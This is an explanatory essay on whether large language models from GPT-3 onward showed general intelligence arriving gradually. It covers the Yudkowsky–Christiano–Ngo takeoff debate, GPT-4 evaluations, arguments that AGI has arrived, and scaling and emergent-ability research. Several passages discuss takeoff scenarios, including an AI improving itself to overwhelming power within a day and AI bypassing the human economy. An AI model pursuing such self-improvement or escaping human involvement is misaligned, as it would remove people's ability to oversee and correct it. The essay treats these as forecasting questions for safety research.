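# Did large language models show general intelligence arriving gradually?

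## GPT-3 and two readings of what it lacked

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict which word comes next. Before such models, most AI systems did only the one task they were built for, such as playing chess or translating. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, could translate, answer trivia questions, do simple arithmetic and write passable news articles, although OpenAI had not trained it specifically for any of these tasks. Its successor GPT-4 (2023) did well on many exams written for people. Both models also failed at things that a person with comparable abilities would find easy.

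Researchers drew opposite conclusions about generality, meaning the ability to do many different kinds of task, including new ones, without being specially built or trained for each. Some took the models as evidence that generality increases by degrees, with useful systems all along the way. Others, above all Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, held that the decisive part was still missing and could appear abruptly. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, explains why people care about the answer. If powerful AI arrives gradually, there is time to test slightly weaker systems and get governments on board, but if it arrives suddenly, the safety work has to be ready beforehand, without having been tried out.

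### How one training task yields many abilities

In training, a language model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure, gradient descent, then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to give the token that came next a higher probability. Training lowers the loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

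This procedure has no separate objective for translation or arithmetic, but text is full of both. A model will do badly at continuing "the French word for cheese is" unless it has learned some French, and badly at continuing a page of worked sums unless it has learned some arithmetic. One objective therefore rewards many skills at once, each to the extent that it helps with prediction.

GPT-3 was mostly a bigger version of its predecessor, GPT-2. It had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model that used all its parameters at once (Brown, Mann and colleagues, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), it was trained on 300 billion tokens and kept GPT-2's design except for a change in the attention patterns, which govern how the model draws on earlier words. Improving a model this way, with more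 parameters, data and computation but little change in design, is called scaling.

People were surprised that GPT-3 could do a task given only a prompt. The usual method at the time was fine-tuning, which meant collecting thousands or hundreds of thousands of labelled examples and training the model further on them. With GPT-3, the user wrote an instruction, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the model continued the text accordingly, with no change to its parameters. This is called in-context learning. Earlier attempts at it had gone poorly, and GPT-2 had correctly answered only 4% of a standard set of factual questions. Brown and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly answered 64.3% of the questions on the trivia test TriviaQA from an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example in the prompt and 71.2% with several. The last figure matched the best fine-tuned systems that also had to answer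 from memory. GPT-3 could also unscramble words and use a made-up word in a sentence after seeing a single definition. It struggled with other tests, including one on whether one statement follows from another.

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 was learning a new task from the prompt or recognising one it had already seen in training, and they chose their terms to cover both possibilities. The difference matters because if GPT-3 was only recognising tasks, its breadth came from the breadth of the internet, and it might be unable to do a truly unfamiliar task.

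OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does not disclose the model's size or the computation used to train it, but describes a model of the same family that accepts images as well as text. After training the model to predict the next token, OpenAI used human ratings of its answers to shape its behaviour. The model did about as well on multiple-choice exam questions before this second stage as after it, so its exam ability seems to come mostly from predicting text. On a test spanning 57 academic and professional subjects, it scored 86.4%, compared with 70.0% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

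GPT-4's most famous result was a simulated bar exam score in the top tenth of test-takers, where GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom tenth. That ranking was too high. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) cites a 2023 reanalysis by Martinez that put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of people taking the exam in July and at the 45th among qualified attorneys. GPT-4's results were also oddly uneven across tests. It scored below the 5th percentile in competitive programming, and lower than GPT-3.5 on one school mathematics contest. OpenAI also reported that, like earlier models, GPT-4 made up facts, made reasoning errors, and did not learn from experience.

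### Three senses of "gradual"

The fullest debate about what all this meant took place in late 2021, before GPT-4 existed. Yudkowsky argued with two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano (who had worked at OpenAI) and Richard Ngo, in online conversations that MIRI later published. The logs are hard to follow, partly because the debaters keep switching between three questions: whether measured ability rises smoothly, whether one underlying capacity is still missing, and whether the effects on the world will be smooth.

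Smoothness of measured ability is the easiest of these to check, and it holds very well for loss. OpenAI fitted a curve of the form L(C) = aC^b + c to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation, where C is the computation used in training and c is the loss that would remain however much computation was used. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. The evidence on particular skills is less clear, since some seemed to be absent in small models and to appear abruptly in large ones.

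The debaters called the missing capacity the core of generality. They meant a single capacity that supposedly underlies general intelligence, without which a system has breadth but no depth. Smooth scaling curves do not rule it out. When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed what a curve would look like as a system acquired the core, Yudkowsky said his view could survive a curve with no big jump. The system that acquired the core might do only slightly better on existing tests and then improve much faster on tasks that few people were measuring.

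Effects on the world can be abrupt even if the underlying ability grows gradually. An Astral Codex Ten essay imagines an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about a benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed, though the rate of progress is the same. Gradual progress can also be fast. A later essay on the same blog, *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden steps but which nobody should ski down. In the forecast it discusses, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

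### Christiano: a weaker version of the same thing

In September 2021 Christiano called GPT-3 really dumb and said it gave the impression of not understanding what was going on. But he did not feel that it lacked a single "core of generality", and he expected its successors to "gracefully glide up" to human level and on to the point where they could improve themselves.

Yudkowsky agreed that the impression of not getting it would go away, but he thought this would take a big architectural innovation. Christiano thought that more layers and perhaps a different training objective would be enough. This was about as narrow as their disagreement ever became, and they tried to make it testable. Christiano listed possible design changes and Yudkowsky sorted them into large and small, though several were borderline. Christiano then pointed out that by this standard the field was already making large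 changes more than once a year. So finding a new component in a later model would settle little unless we also knew whether it let the model do a different kind of thing or merely saved computation.

Christiano expected general intelligence to arrive gradually mainly because of the history of technology. Important inventions usually have worse predecessors that already work. Early computers, aeroplanes, cars and semiconductors were all feeble, and became important through years of improvement. The Wright brothers' aeroplane, for example, had to get much better before it mattered economically. This happens because somebody will build a poor version of a valuable capability as soon as that version is worth having. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano applied this even to the most extreme case, an AI that could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day. He argued that years earlier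 there would have been an AI that could do it in a month, and that the earlier AI would have got there first.

Human evolution is a difficult case for Christiano. Astral Codex Ten notes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and again from chimpanzee to human, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano replied that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it could easily leave a simple but enormous improvement unused. AI companies, he argued, are selecting for usefulness and would quickly adopt such an improvement.

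This is a good reply, but it assumes that the companies know where to look, and a firm cannot adopt an improvement that nobody has thought of. Yudkowsky granted that the curve of generality should look somewhat different when people are aiming for it. He insisted only that the human case proves that a small change to a brain can open up a great many domains at once.

### Yudkowsky: breadth without depth

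In the written response to Christiano that opens their discussion, Yudkowsky described GPT-3 as "a weirdly shallow kind of generality". He argued that gradient descent can absorb far more shallow patterns than any animal can, and that the result covers a wide range of domains but is stupider and less deeply general than a chimpanzee.

The conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky comes closest to explaining what "shallow" means here. Ngo proposed comparing GPT-3 with a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 was far below that person. It was better read, which gave it a real advantage in breadth, but "the breadth doesn't add up". He said that such a person, if paid well, could learn to multiply six-digit numbers reliably, which GPT-3 could not do. Ngo suggested an experiment: give people an economics textbook for a month, then ask them and GPT-3 questions about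 inflation. Yudkowsky rejected it because GPT-3 had not learned from textbooks, so the human and the machine would not be working from the same material. Ngo then asked about a future model that could hold its own in debate with a professor of economics. Yudkowsky said that it could do this with points it had read elsewhere and still be unable to do science.

He did not expect scaling to fix the problem. He told Christiano that GPT-3, enlarged in the most direct way, would still be "lacking a deep core". He added that some trick might work much better than he expected, which made the claim hard to bet on.

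A reader of the published discussion compared the two views using engines. In this analogy, Christiano thinks 95% of a general intelligence can exist as a weaker engine that runs and has measurable output. It might be 80% as powerful as the complete engine, or only 2%. Yudkowsky thinks 95% of a general intelligence is a steam engine missing its pistons, in a locomotive that people can push at one kilometre an hour. Once the pistons are fitted, the locomotive accelerates to a hundred without ever running steadily at twenty.

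Other readers objected that real steam engines developed as Christiano would expect. The early ones were inefficient pumps, and engines needed many improvements before they could move their own weight. The reply in Yudkowsky's defense was that the first atomic bombs were crude beside later ones but still destroyed cities, because what a first working version can do depends on the physics, not on whether it is a prototype.

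The locomotive comparison also shows why GPT-3's usefulness could not settle the question. A moving locomotive may be running weakly under its own power, or people may be pushing it. With GPT-3, a person chose the task, wrote the prompt, threw away the bad answers and decided what to do with the good ones. To tell which explanation fits, we would need to know how much GPT-3 could do without this help.

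### Thresholds, and the people who fill the gaps

The argument about missing pistons rests on a more general claim. Yudkowsky told Ngo that complicated systems often contain thresholds as well as smooth functions, and that we imagine one smooth function only when we do not know what is inside. His favourite illustration, in his exchange with Christiano, was the nuclear chain reaction. If each generation of neutrons produces 0.999 times as many in the next, the population shrinks to about one part in 22,000 after ten thousand generations. If the factor is 1.001, a change of only 0.2%, the population grows about 22,000-fold. For the same reason, he said, a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact.

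This is logically correct, and Christiano did not need to deny it. It shows that thresholds can occur, but not that one lies between GPT-3 and human-level intelligence.

In his recorded conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo argued that thresholds would matter less for AI than they did for our ancestors, because people will be on hand to do whatever AI cannot. An AI that can do nine steps of a ten-step job is already valuable if a person can do the tenth, so gaining the last ability changes output only modestly. Ngo suggested that culture was a sharp threshold for early humans because there was no other intelligent species from which they could have picked it up bit by bit.

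Yudkowsky accepted much of this, and said that people filling the gaps was part of why he expected AI to have little effect on economic output until it could bypass the human economy altogether. Before that, businesses would add the one thing AI does well to an otherwise human process, take the profit and attempt nothing more ambitious. Entirely new undertakings would have to wait, since they depend on many different abilities that humans lack.

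So Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that human help makes progress smoother while AI can do only part of the work. The remaining question is what happens when the humans drop out. In his 2018 essay on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from modest effects on the world to transforming it, Christiano argued that by the time people leave a process, they will be adding only a little to its output, so their leaving will change little. Yudkowsky replied, in the commentary that precedes his exchange with Christiano, that humans were not removed from the game of Go this way. Christiano's argument is the stronger one for ordinary commercial work, where firms can hand over one step at a time, but it is weaker for tasks in which every human check slows the machine down by a factor of thousands, because humans can then be a bottleneck until they leave.

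### What GPT-3 was evidence for

In Ngo and Yudkowsky, Ngo asked how far GPT-3 supported Christiano's view. Yudkowsky answered that it was some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, one of the researchers behind GPT-3 and by then head of the AI company Anthropic. Yudkowsky thought Amodei's view was close to Christiano's, and he gave Amodei credit because Amodei seemed to have made something like a prediction in advance. But the evidence did not persuade Yudkowsky that the same design would reach human level with 300 trillion parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 had.

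Later in the same conversation he concluded from GPT-3 that AI was advancing faster than he had expected, and that producing such text took shallower thinking than he had expected. The second conclusion is risky. If every success is taken to prove that the task was shallow, no success can count against the claim that the core is missing. The inference is legitimate only for someone who says beforehand which tasks are deep. Ngo saw this when he complained that Yudkowsky's position made it hard to find a test on which they disagreed.

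Yudkowsky partly addressed this. He told Ngo that depth meant throwing away the generalisations behind one's previous answers, inventing new ways to represent a problem and working out which questions to ask, all in unfamiliar domains where training on a billion examples is impossible. His test case was inventing nanotechnology. Even here, he could imagine being surprised by a machine that did good science by having ten thousand shallow thoughts a minute and no deep ones.

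## Hands-on tests of GPT-4 and the claim that general intelligence had arrived

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, a Microsoft team led by Sébastien Bubeck published a paper called *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that can do nearly all the intellectual tasks people can. Bubeck's team wrote that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI. According to BigDATAwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023), the team had spent six months with the model while working to build it into Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They used an unrestricted version from before OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 for the public.

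### Unicorns and eggs

In a 2023 interview for Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers*, Bubeck explained how the team tested GPT-4. They gave up on standard benchmarks because they did not know what text OpenAI had used in training, and any published test might be in it. Google had hidden a code in Big Bench, a collection of tests, so that people could tell whether a model had been trained on it, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Exams for people had a different problem because they assume a lot about the candidate. GPT-4 outscored every human user of a site that offered a mock interview for a programming job at Amazon, but such interviews don't test whether a candidate will remember today's work tomorrow, which GPT-4 would not do.

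So the team made up tasks that they thought nobody had put online. Bubeck's favourite was asking GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams with code. The drawing was abstract and imperfect, but it had a horn, a tail and legs. Bubeck was "pretty sure" that there were no TikZ unicorns online, since nobody would have a reason to make one. He ran further experiments to confirm that GPT-4 had not copied the drawing.

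Another task was to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail so that they would not fall over. Fox Business' *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance* quotes GPT-4's answer, which put the book at the bottom, the eggs in rows on top of it, then the laptop, the bottle and finally the nail, point upwards. The arrangement is sensible, but one of the reasons GPT-4 gave for it is nonsense. It said the sharp tip would keep the nail from sliding off the bottle, which the tip cannot do when it points up.

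Bubeck told Microsoft Research that GPT-4 could solve olympiad-level mathematics problems but could also get simple additions wrong. When he gave it a short sum and asked which single digit to change to reach a different total, it guessed without trying the options, then produced bad arithmetic to justify the guess. He attributed this to the model writing one word after another without a plan, so that an early mistake becomes part of the text it has to continue.

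In the interview, Bubeck explained what the team meant by "incomplete" and accepted the label "lowercase" AGI for GPT-4. It could discuss any topic, reason about it and use tools, including ones he had just invented and described to it. But it could not remember anything from one session to the next, or learn a new concept without retraining. He thought that with both abilities it would deserve to be called AGI in capitals. He did not require it to handle every possible environment or act optimally, since people do neither.

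This list of missing parts does not fit neatly into the debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Bubeck thought, as Christiano would, that general intelligence was already partly working, but he also thought it needed new components. He guessed that the generality came from varied data, which forces a network to find general principles that it can reuse. He described training one network on systems of equations with three unknowns and a second on the same equations plus Wikipedia. The first failed on systems with four unknowns, while the second could handle four and five. If he is right, ordinary scaling could produce something like a core of generality. But he gave no figures in the interview, and he called the larger claim, that GPT-4 had to become intelligent to make sense of its data, a reasonable hypothesis that might take decades to check.

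### What outsiders could check

Nobody outside Microsoft and OpenAI could repeat the tests. Fox Business reported that the team had used an early version of GPT-4, and Microsoft said the public version was less powerful. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, was more troubled by the secrecy about the training data. He argued that other scientists cannot test the claim that a model reasons unless they can find out whether a problem was in its training data. He also passed on a complaint from the computer scientist Ernest Davis that OpenAI had started to add users' experiments to its training data. If so, researchers could not assume that a puzzle was still new to the model after its first use.

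Readers also see only the conversations that the team chose to print, and don't know how many it left out. Bubeck and his colleagues did print failures, which helps. Still, from striking successes and failures readers can learn what a model can sometimes do, but very little about how often it does it. This is a serious gap for the question of gradual arrival, because if general intelligence were arriving gradually, we would expect the success rate to rise.

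Memorisation was a reasonable worry too. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a programming benchmark on which GPT-4 did extremely well with problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse with later ones. GPT-4 may also have relied on memorisation for some of the tasks in the Microsoft paper. One was to prove, in rhyme, that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The proof is in many textbooks, so only the rhyming was new. The unicorn is a better test because, even if GPT-4 had seen code for drawing horses and horns, combining them would have taken more than recall.

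Work with later models has answered the memorisation objection, at least in mathematics. Bubeck said in 2023 that a proof of a theorem no human knew how to prove would convince him beyond doubt. He imagined a future model proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, and writing the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. This more or less happened on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, after dozens of people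 had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked the proof.

Claude could not have memorised this proof, because it did not exist before. Anyone with a large enough computer can check the result, so it does not matter here that Anthropic's training data is private. We cannot tell from the proof how much Claude could have done alone. According to Alpöge's own account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

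The objection about selection is still open, because one success doesn't show that a model is reliable. The Yale Review cites a study in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems, such as the fact that five of the kiwis somebody had picked were small. Every model they tested did substantially worse. Those models are now old, and the result may not hold for current ones. But it shows why hand-picked examples are a poor guide. Success on hard problems was not good evidence that these models would succeed on easy ones, though it would be for a person.

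### The ENIAC argument

The Microsoft team had claimed only "sparks" of general intelligence. Later in 2023, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, by the computer scientists Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, argued that it had already arrived. They first describe how narrow earlier AI was. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, dealt only with bacterial infections, and IBM's Deep Blue only played chess. Even a system trained on several tasks could do only the tasks its engineers had thought of.

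Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue that language models are general in five ways. The models cover any topic that people write about online. They perform many kinds of task, from summarising to customer support. They can work with images, sound and in principle any other kind of data. They handle dozens of languages and can translate even between pairs for which they have seen no translations. And they can follow instructions, through in-context learning. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give this last ability the most weight because it extends a model's range from what was in the training data to whatever a user can describe.

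They then compare these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that we now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was far slower and less reliable than today's computers, but it was already general-purpose because people could program it with loops and conditional instructions. Similarly, they say, language models make things up and get sums wrong, and later ones will do better, but these models are already general. A model without flaws would be a superintelligence, which is a different project.

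They divide critics' objections into two types. A prescriptive objection is that a system does not count as intelligent unless it was built in a certain way, whatever it can do. An empirical objection is that a system built in the wrong way will not work. They reject the prescriptive type outright and say that passing a well-constructed test answers the empirical type. Marcus's view that AI needs machinery for manipulating symbols could be either, depending on whether he would give it up if a system without such machinery succeeded.

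The distinction also helps with Yudkowsky's position. His claim that GPT-3 lacked a core is empirical, because he expected that lack to leave it unable to do certain things, such as invent nanotechnology. The term "well-constructed" is a problem, though, because Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves concede that a model can pass a law or medical exam without being fit to practise, since its training may be narrowly tuned to that kind of question.

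Marcus (2023), writing with Davis in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, accused those who said AGI had arrived of changing its definition. He argued that AGI had always included reliability, and that the models of the day could not dependably multiply five-digit numbers or follow the rules of chess. He was scathing about the statement that such models could competently do pretty much any measurable task that people can do in language, and pointed out that no model could cross-examine a hostile witness. He also denied that usefulness for unplanned purposes amounts to general intelligence. He gave the example of graphics chips, which were designed for video games and turned out to be good for training neural networks, but which nobody calls AGI.

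His best point is that "until we get to the finish line, we can't know the route." We can say that ENIAC had the essential property of a computer because we know what computers became. In 2023 nobody had seen a finished AGI, so nobody could say that its most important parts were already in place. But his argument that practitioners would use language models for everything if they were AGI is weak, because people are generally intelligent and still use calculators.

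In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) agree that generality is crucial, but they also rate systems on performance. An "Emerging" AGI is at least equal to an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "Competent" one matches the median skilled adult on most of them, and there are three higher levels. They rated ChatGPT and its 2023 rivals "Emerging" and said that no public system had reached "Competent". Such a scale makes it natural to speak of gradual arrival, but Morris and colleagues warn that progress between levels may be nonlinear, and that a system able to learn new skills might begin to improve much faster.

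### A discontinuity in something continuous

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig say there is a "meaningful discontinuity" between narrow and general intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that general intelligence is continuous. For the second claim, they cite work by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues on how the choice of metric can make steady improvement look sudden.

The change from narrow systems to language models can be both discontinuous and continuous if the two descriptions concern different quantities. Control over what a system may attempt changed abruptly, because engineers settle that in advance for a narrow system, while a user can give a language model any task that fits in a prompt. How well the system does those tasks changes continuously. ENIAC illustrates the distinction, since a machine is either programmable or not, but speed comes in degrees.

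GPT-2 complicates this reading. Users could type any request into it too, but it answered badly. If accepting any request were enough, GPT-2 would already have been general. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig require more, since they say that newer models do unfamiliar tasks *competently*. But competence comes in degrees, so someone has to choose how much is enough to count as general intelligence.

The comparison with computers hides this problem. It is mathematically proven that a general-purpose computer can run any program another computer can, given enough time and memory, which is why a slow computer is still fully a computer. No such theorem shows that a language model that does a task poorly will succeed at it if we wait.

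So the claim of gradual arrival holds here in a limited form, for competence at tasks that users put in a prompt. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, the ability to follow new instructions went from nearly useless to patchy to fairly good, as Christiano would expect. The argument about metrics supports even less, since it concerns particular skills such as five-digit arithmetic. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig take it too far when they suggest that the gap between humans and other great apes may be equally illusory, because they offer no measurements of apes. And if they are right about the discontinuity, then Yudkowsky has an example of what he was talking about, a change in how people built AI that opened up many domains at once.

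### The argument in *Nature*

By 2026 the models were much stronger, and Chen, Belkin and colleagues made a more careful version of the claim. Their comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), concluded that current language models are generally intelligent by any reasonable standard. Their starting point, quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, is that a general intelligence can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. They add that we judge whether other people understand by what they say and do, as the evidence accumulates, and never look inside their heads to confirm it.

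According to Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, Chen and colleagues sort this evidence into three tiers. The lowest is holding an adequate conversation, as in the Turing test, where a machine tries to pass for human in a written exchange. In a 2025 experiment, judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the humans. The second, expert tier includes gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The third, superhuman tier is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues argue that models have reached the lower two tiers, and that if the third were required to count as generally intelligent, nearly everyone we know would be excluded.

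The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, raised an old objection to any test based on behaviour. A gigantic look-up table that listed a good reply to every possible conversation would pass the test without being intelligent at all. Maudlin argued that intelligence depends on whether a system produces its answers in something like the way we do. He said we can assume this of a person who talks sense, but not of a machine that does.

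The table shows that good answers do not logically guarantee intelligence, but it would have to be larger than the visible universe, so its implications for real models are less clear. Maudlin replied by citing language models as proof that an unintelligent system can be much smaller, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. The Riemann proof makes the comparison harder to sustain, because whoever filled in the table would have needed to know the proof already.

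In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) gave another version of the argument from unlike mechanisms. Vannacci argued that we credit people with intelligence because we have no other explanation of their behaviour. For language models we have one, the statistical prediction of tokens, so there is nothing left for intelligence to explain. No machine seems able to meet this standard, because every machine's behaviour follows from its mechanism. Ours presumably does too, and a complete neuroscience would not show that people had been unintelligent. Besides, "it predicts tokens" describes what the model does at each step without explaining how it gets a difficult prediction right. Leon Bergen, one of the four *Nature* authors, told Johnson that we still lack a detailed account of this.

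The objection about agency is stronger. Will Conner, another commenter at Daily Nous, suggested that general intelligence requires forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursuing them adaptively. Chen and colleagues admit that models mostly act when a user sets them a task, but compare the models to the oracle at Delphi, which could have been intelligent even though it answered only when asked. This is a fair point about the word "intelligence", but who sets the goals still matters, because an AI that needs people to choose its problems and judge its answers will affect the world only as fast as those people can work.

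In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued that similar behaviour can come from different processes, as when pigeons learn to pick out photographs with people in them. They also argued that models lack lasting goals and depend on humans to frame tasks and correct errors. Models had by then proved some open conjectures from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list. They discounted these proofs, partly because some of the problems were obscure rather than deep, and partly because the models had recombined known techniques. The first reason cannot apply to the Riemann hypothesis. The second might, though human mathematicians also prove many of their theorems by recombining known techniques.

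Some of this dispute is about words. Daniel Story complained at Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then call it bias when someone mentions human abilities that involve a body. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's reply, faults the question for switching from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they were the same.

Even if Chen and colleagues are right, their conclusion is about where AI stood in early 2026, not how it got there. Ability could have risen steadily from GPT-2 onwards, or most of it could have come from one change in training the year before. They also say that any exact threshold for general intelligence is arbitrary. If so, it did not arrive on a particular day, whether progress was fast or slow.

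Chen and colleagues' conclusion also doesn't contradict Yudkowsky, who granted in 2021 that GPT-3 had a shallow kind of generality. By depth, they mean strong performance within each field, while Yudkowsky meant the ability to rethink unfamiliar problems. The Riemann proof is better evidence on this second kind of depth than any exam. Anthropic reports that Claude had earlier tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but found a lesser new result in the process. This fits Christiano's view, which predicts a weak version of an ability before a strong one, although two attempts are too few to show how gradually the ability improved.

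## What benchmark curves show about gradual and sudden gains

Researchers learn more about how an ability grows by giving the same test to many models of different sizes and plotting the scores than by comparing two attempts at one theorem. However, the shape of the curve depends heavily on what they plot.

Prediction error, or loss, gives the smoothest curves. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in computation cuts it by about the same percentage. Four months later, the GPT-3 results followed the same trend over a further hundredfold increase in computation, with only small deviations.

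GPT-3's arithmetic improved much less steadily with size. OpenAI trained the model in eight sizes. The second largest, with 13 billion parameters, got about half of two-digit sums right and failed at least 90% of the time on anything harder. The largest got nearly all two-digit sums and 80% of three-digit additions right.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected many results of this kind and used the term emergent abilities for those that seem absent in smaller models and appear abruptly in larger ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their definition for prompted tasks as performance at chance up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it. Their examples included multi-step reasoning. If such jumps are real, a developer could train a somewhat larger model and get a skill that smaller models showed no sign of. Wei and colleagues warned, however, that the scoring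 might explain some of the jumps.

### How scoring can produce a jump

Suppose a model has to give a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the chance of getting the whole answer right rises from about 3% to 33% to 77%, while the average number of correct digits rises from 2.5 to 4 to 4.75. The second step accounts for most of the gain in whole answers but only a third of the gain in digits. With longer answers, whole-answer accuracy rises later and more suddenly. For twenty digits, the same values of p would give practically zero, 1% and 36%.

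Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that most emergent abilities come about this way. They examined the GPT-3 family's answers to two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions. Performance jumped at the largest model size when they scored answers as right or wrong, but the same answers improved steadily with size when they counted how many tokens would have to change to correct them. When they added more test questions, even the small models scored slightly better than chance.

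They then looked at Big Bench, where researchers had found many of the jumps. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed any emergence, and over 92% of the claimed cases came from two of them, exact match and multiple-choice grading, neither of which gives partial credit. Finally, they produced "emergent" abilities on purpose in image-recognition networks by scoring gradual learning with all-or-nothing metrics. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig relied on this work for their claim of continuity.

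The count of metrics is less decisive than it looks because it depends on a strict cut-off. Schaeffer and colleagues divided the range of scores by the median step between them. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The range is 85 points and the median step is 10. The result, 8.5, is too low to count as emergence, although most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump.

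Partial credit is a good way to detect a skill that is still developing, but a person who needs a sum done can't use an answer with only four of its five digits correct. So the jump in fully correct answers can be real for users even if the model itself improved gradually.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Some jumps remain when the scoring is smooth. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), tested models at intermediate points in training on two large multiple-choice exams. They recorded accuracy, the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth. All three measures began to improve only after the training loss fell below a certain level. This is a mild threshold, because it marks where improvement starts,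 and a model can still improve slowly from there.

For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained small models many times, changing only the random seed. They tested some of the models on additions longer than any in the training data. The results fell into two clusters, one of models that had learned the skill and one of models that had not. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure, the loss on whichever token the model predicted worst. If larger models land in the successful cluster more often, the average over many runs will rise smoothly with model size, even though hardly any single model has partly learned the skill.

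*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise describes abrupt shifts that appear together in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. So a smooth average can hide a threshold, just as a jump on one test can come from the scoring. But these results involve narrow skills in small models, whereas Yudkowsky's core of generality would have to improve a great many skills at once.

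In-context learning is the closest thing in the data to a single improvement that raised scores on many tests. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes work by Lu and colleagues, who concluded that the supposed emergent abilities come from in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. On this account, one improvement largely explains the many jumps. But in-context learning itself improved gradually, which weakens the support this account seems to give Yudkowsky. Across the eight sizes of GPT-3, larger models tended to benefit more from examples in the prompt.

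### Was GPT-3 on trend?

GPT-3's prediction error was close to what someone extending the trend in 2018 would have expected, or slightly lower. On the Penn Treebank, an old test that uses newspaper text, GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.5, compared with 35.8 for GPT-2. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and a perplexity of 20 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

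They could not have predicted from the line that a model with a perplexity of 20.5 would do three-digit addition, or that businesses would pay to use it. They would have needed to know in advance which perplexity goes with which ability, and nobody did. Chess and Go have something like this in the Elo system, which converts a difference in rating into a probability of winning. If a program's rating rises steadily, we can work out roughly when it will start beating professionals, even though its record against them will go from almost no wins to almost all wins quite quickly.

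People who thought GPT-3 was consistent with gradual progress could reasonably reply that every product goes from no revenue to some revenue at some point, and that Christiano never denied such small jumps. Part of the abruptness also came from the release schedule. GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, so a skill that improves over a tenfold range of sizes could go from hopeless to good from one release to the next.

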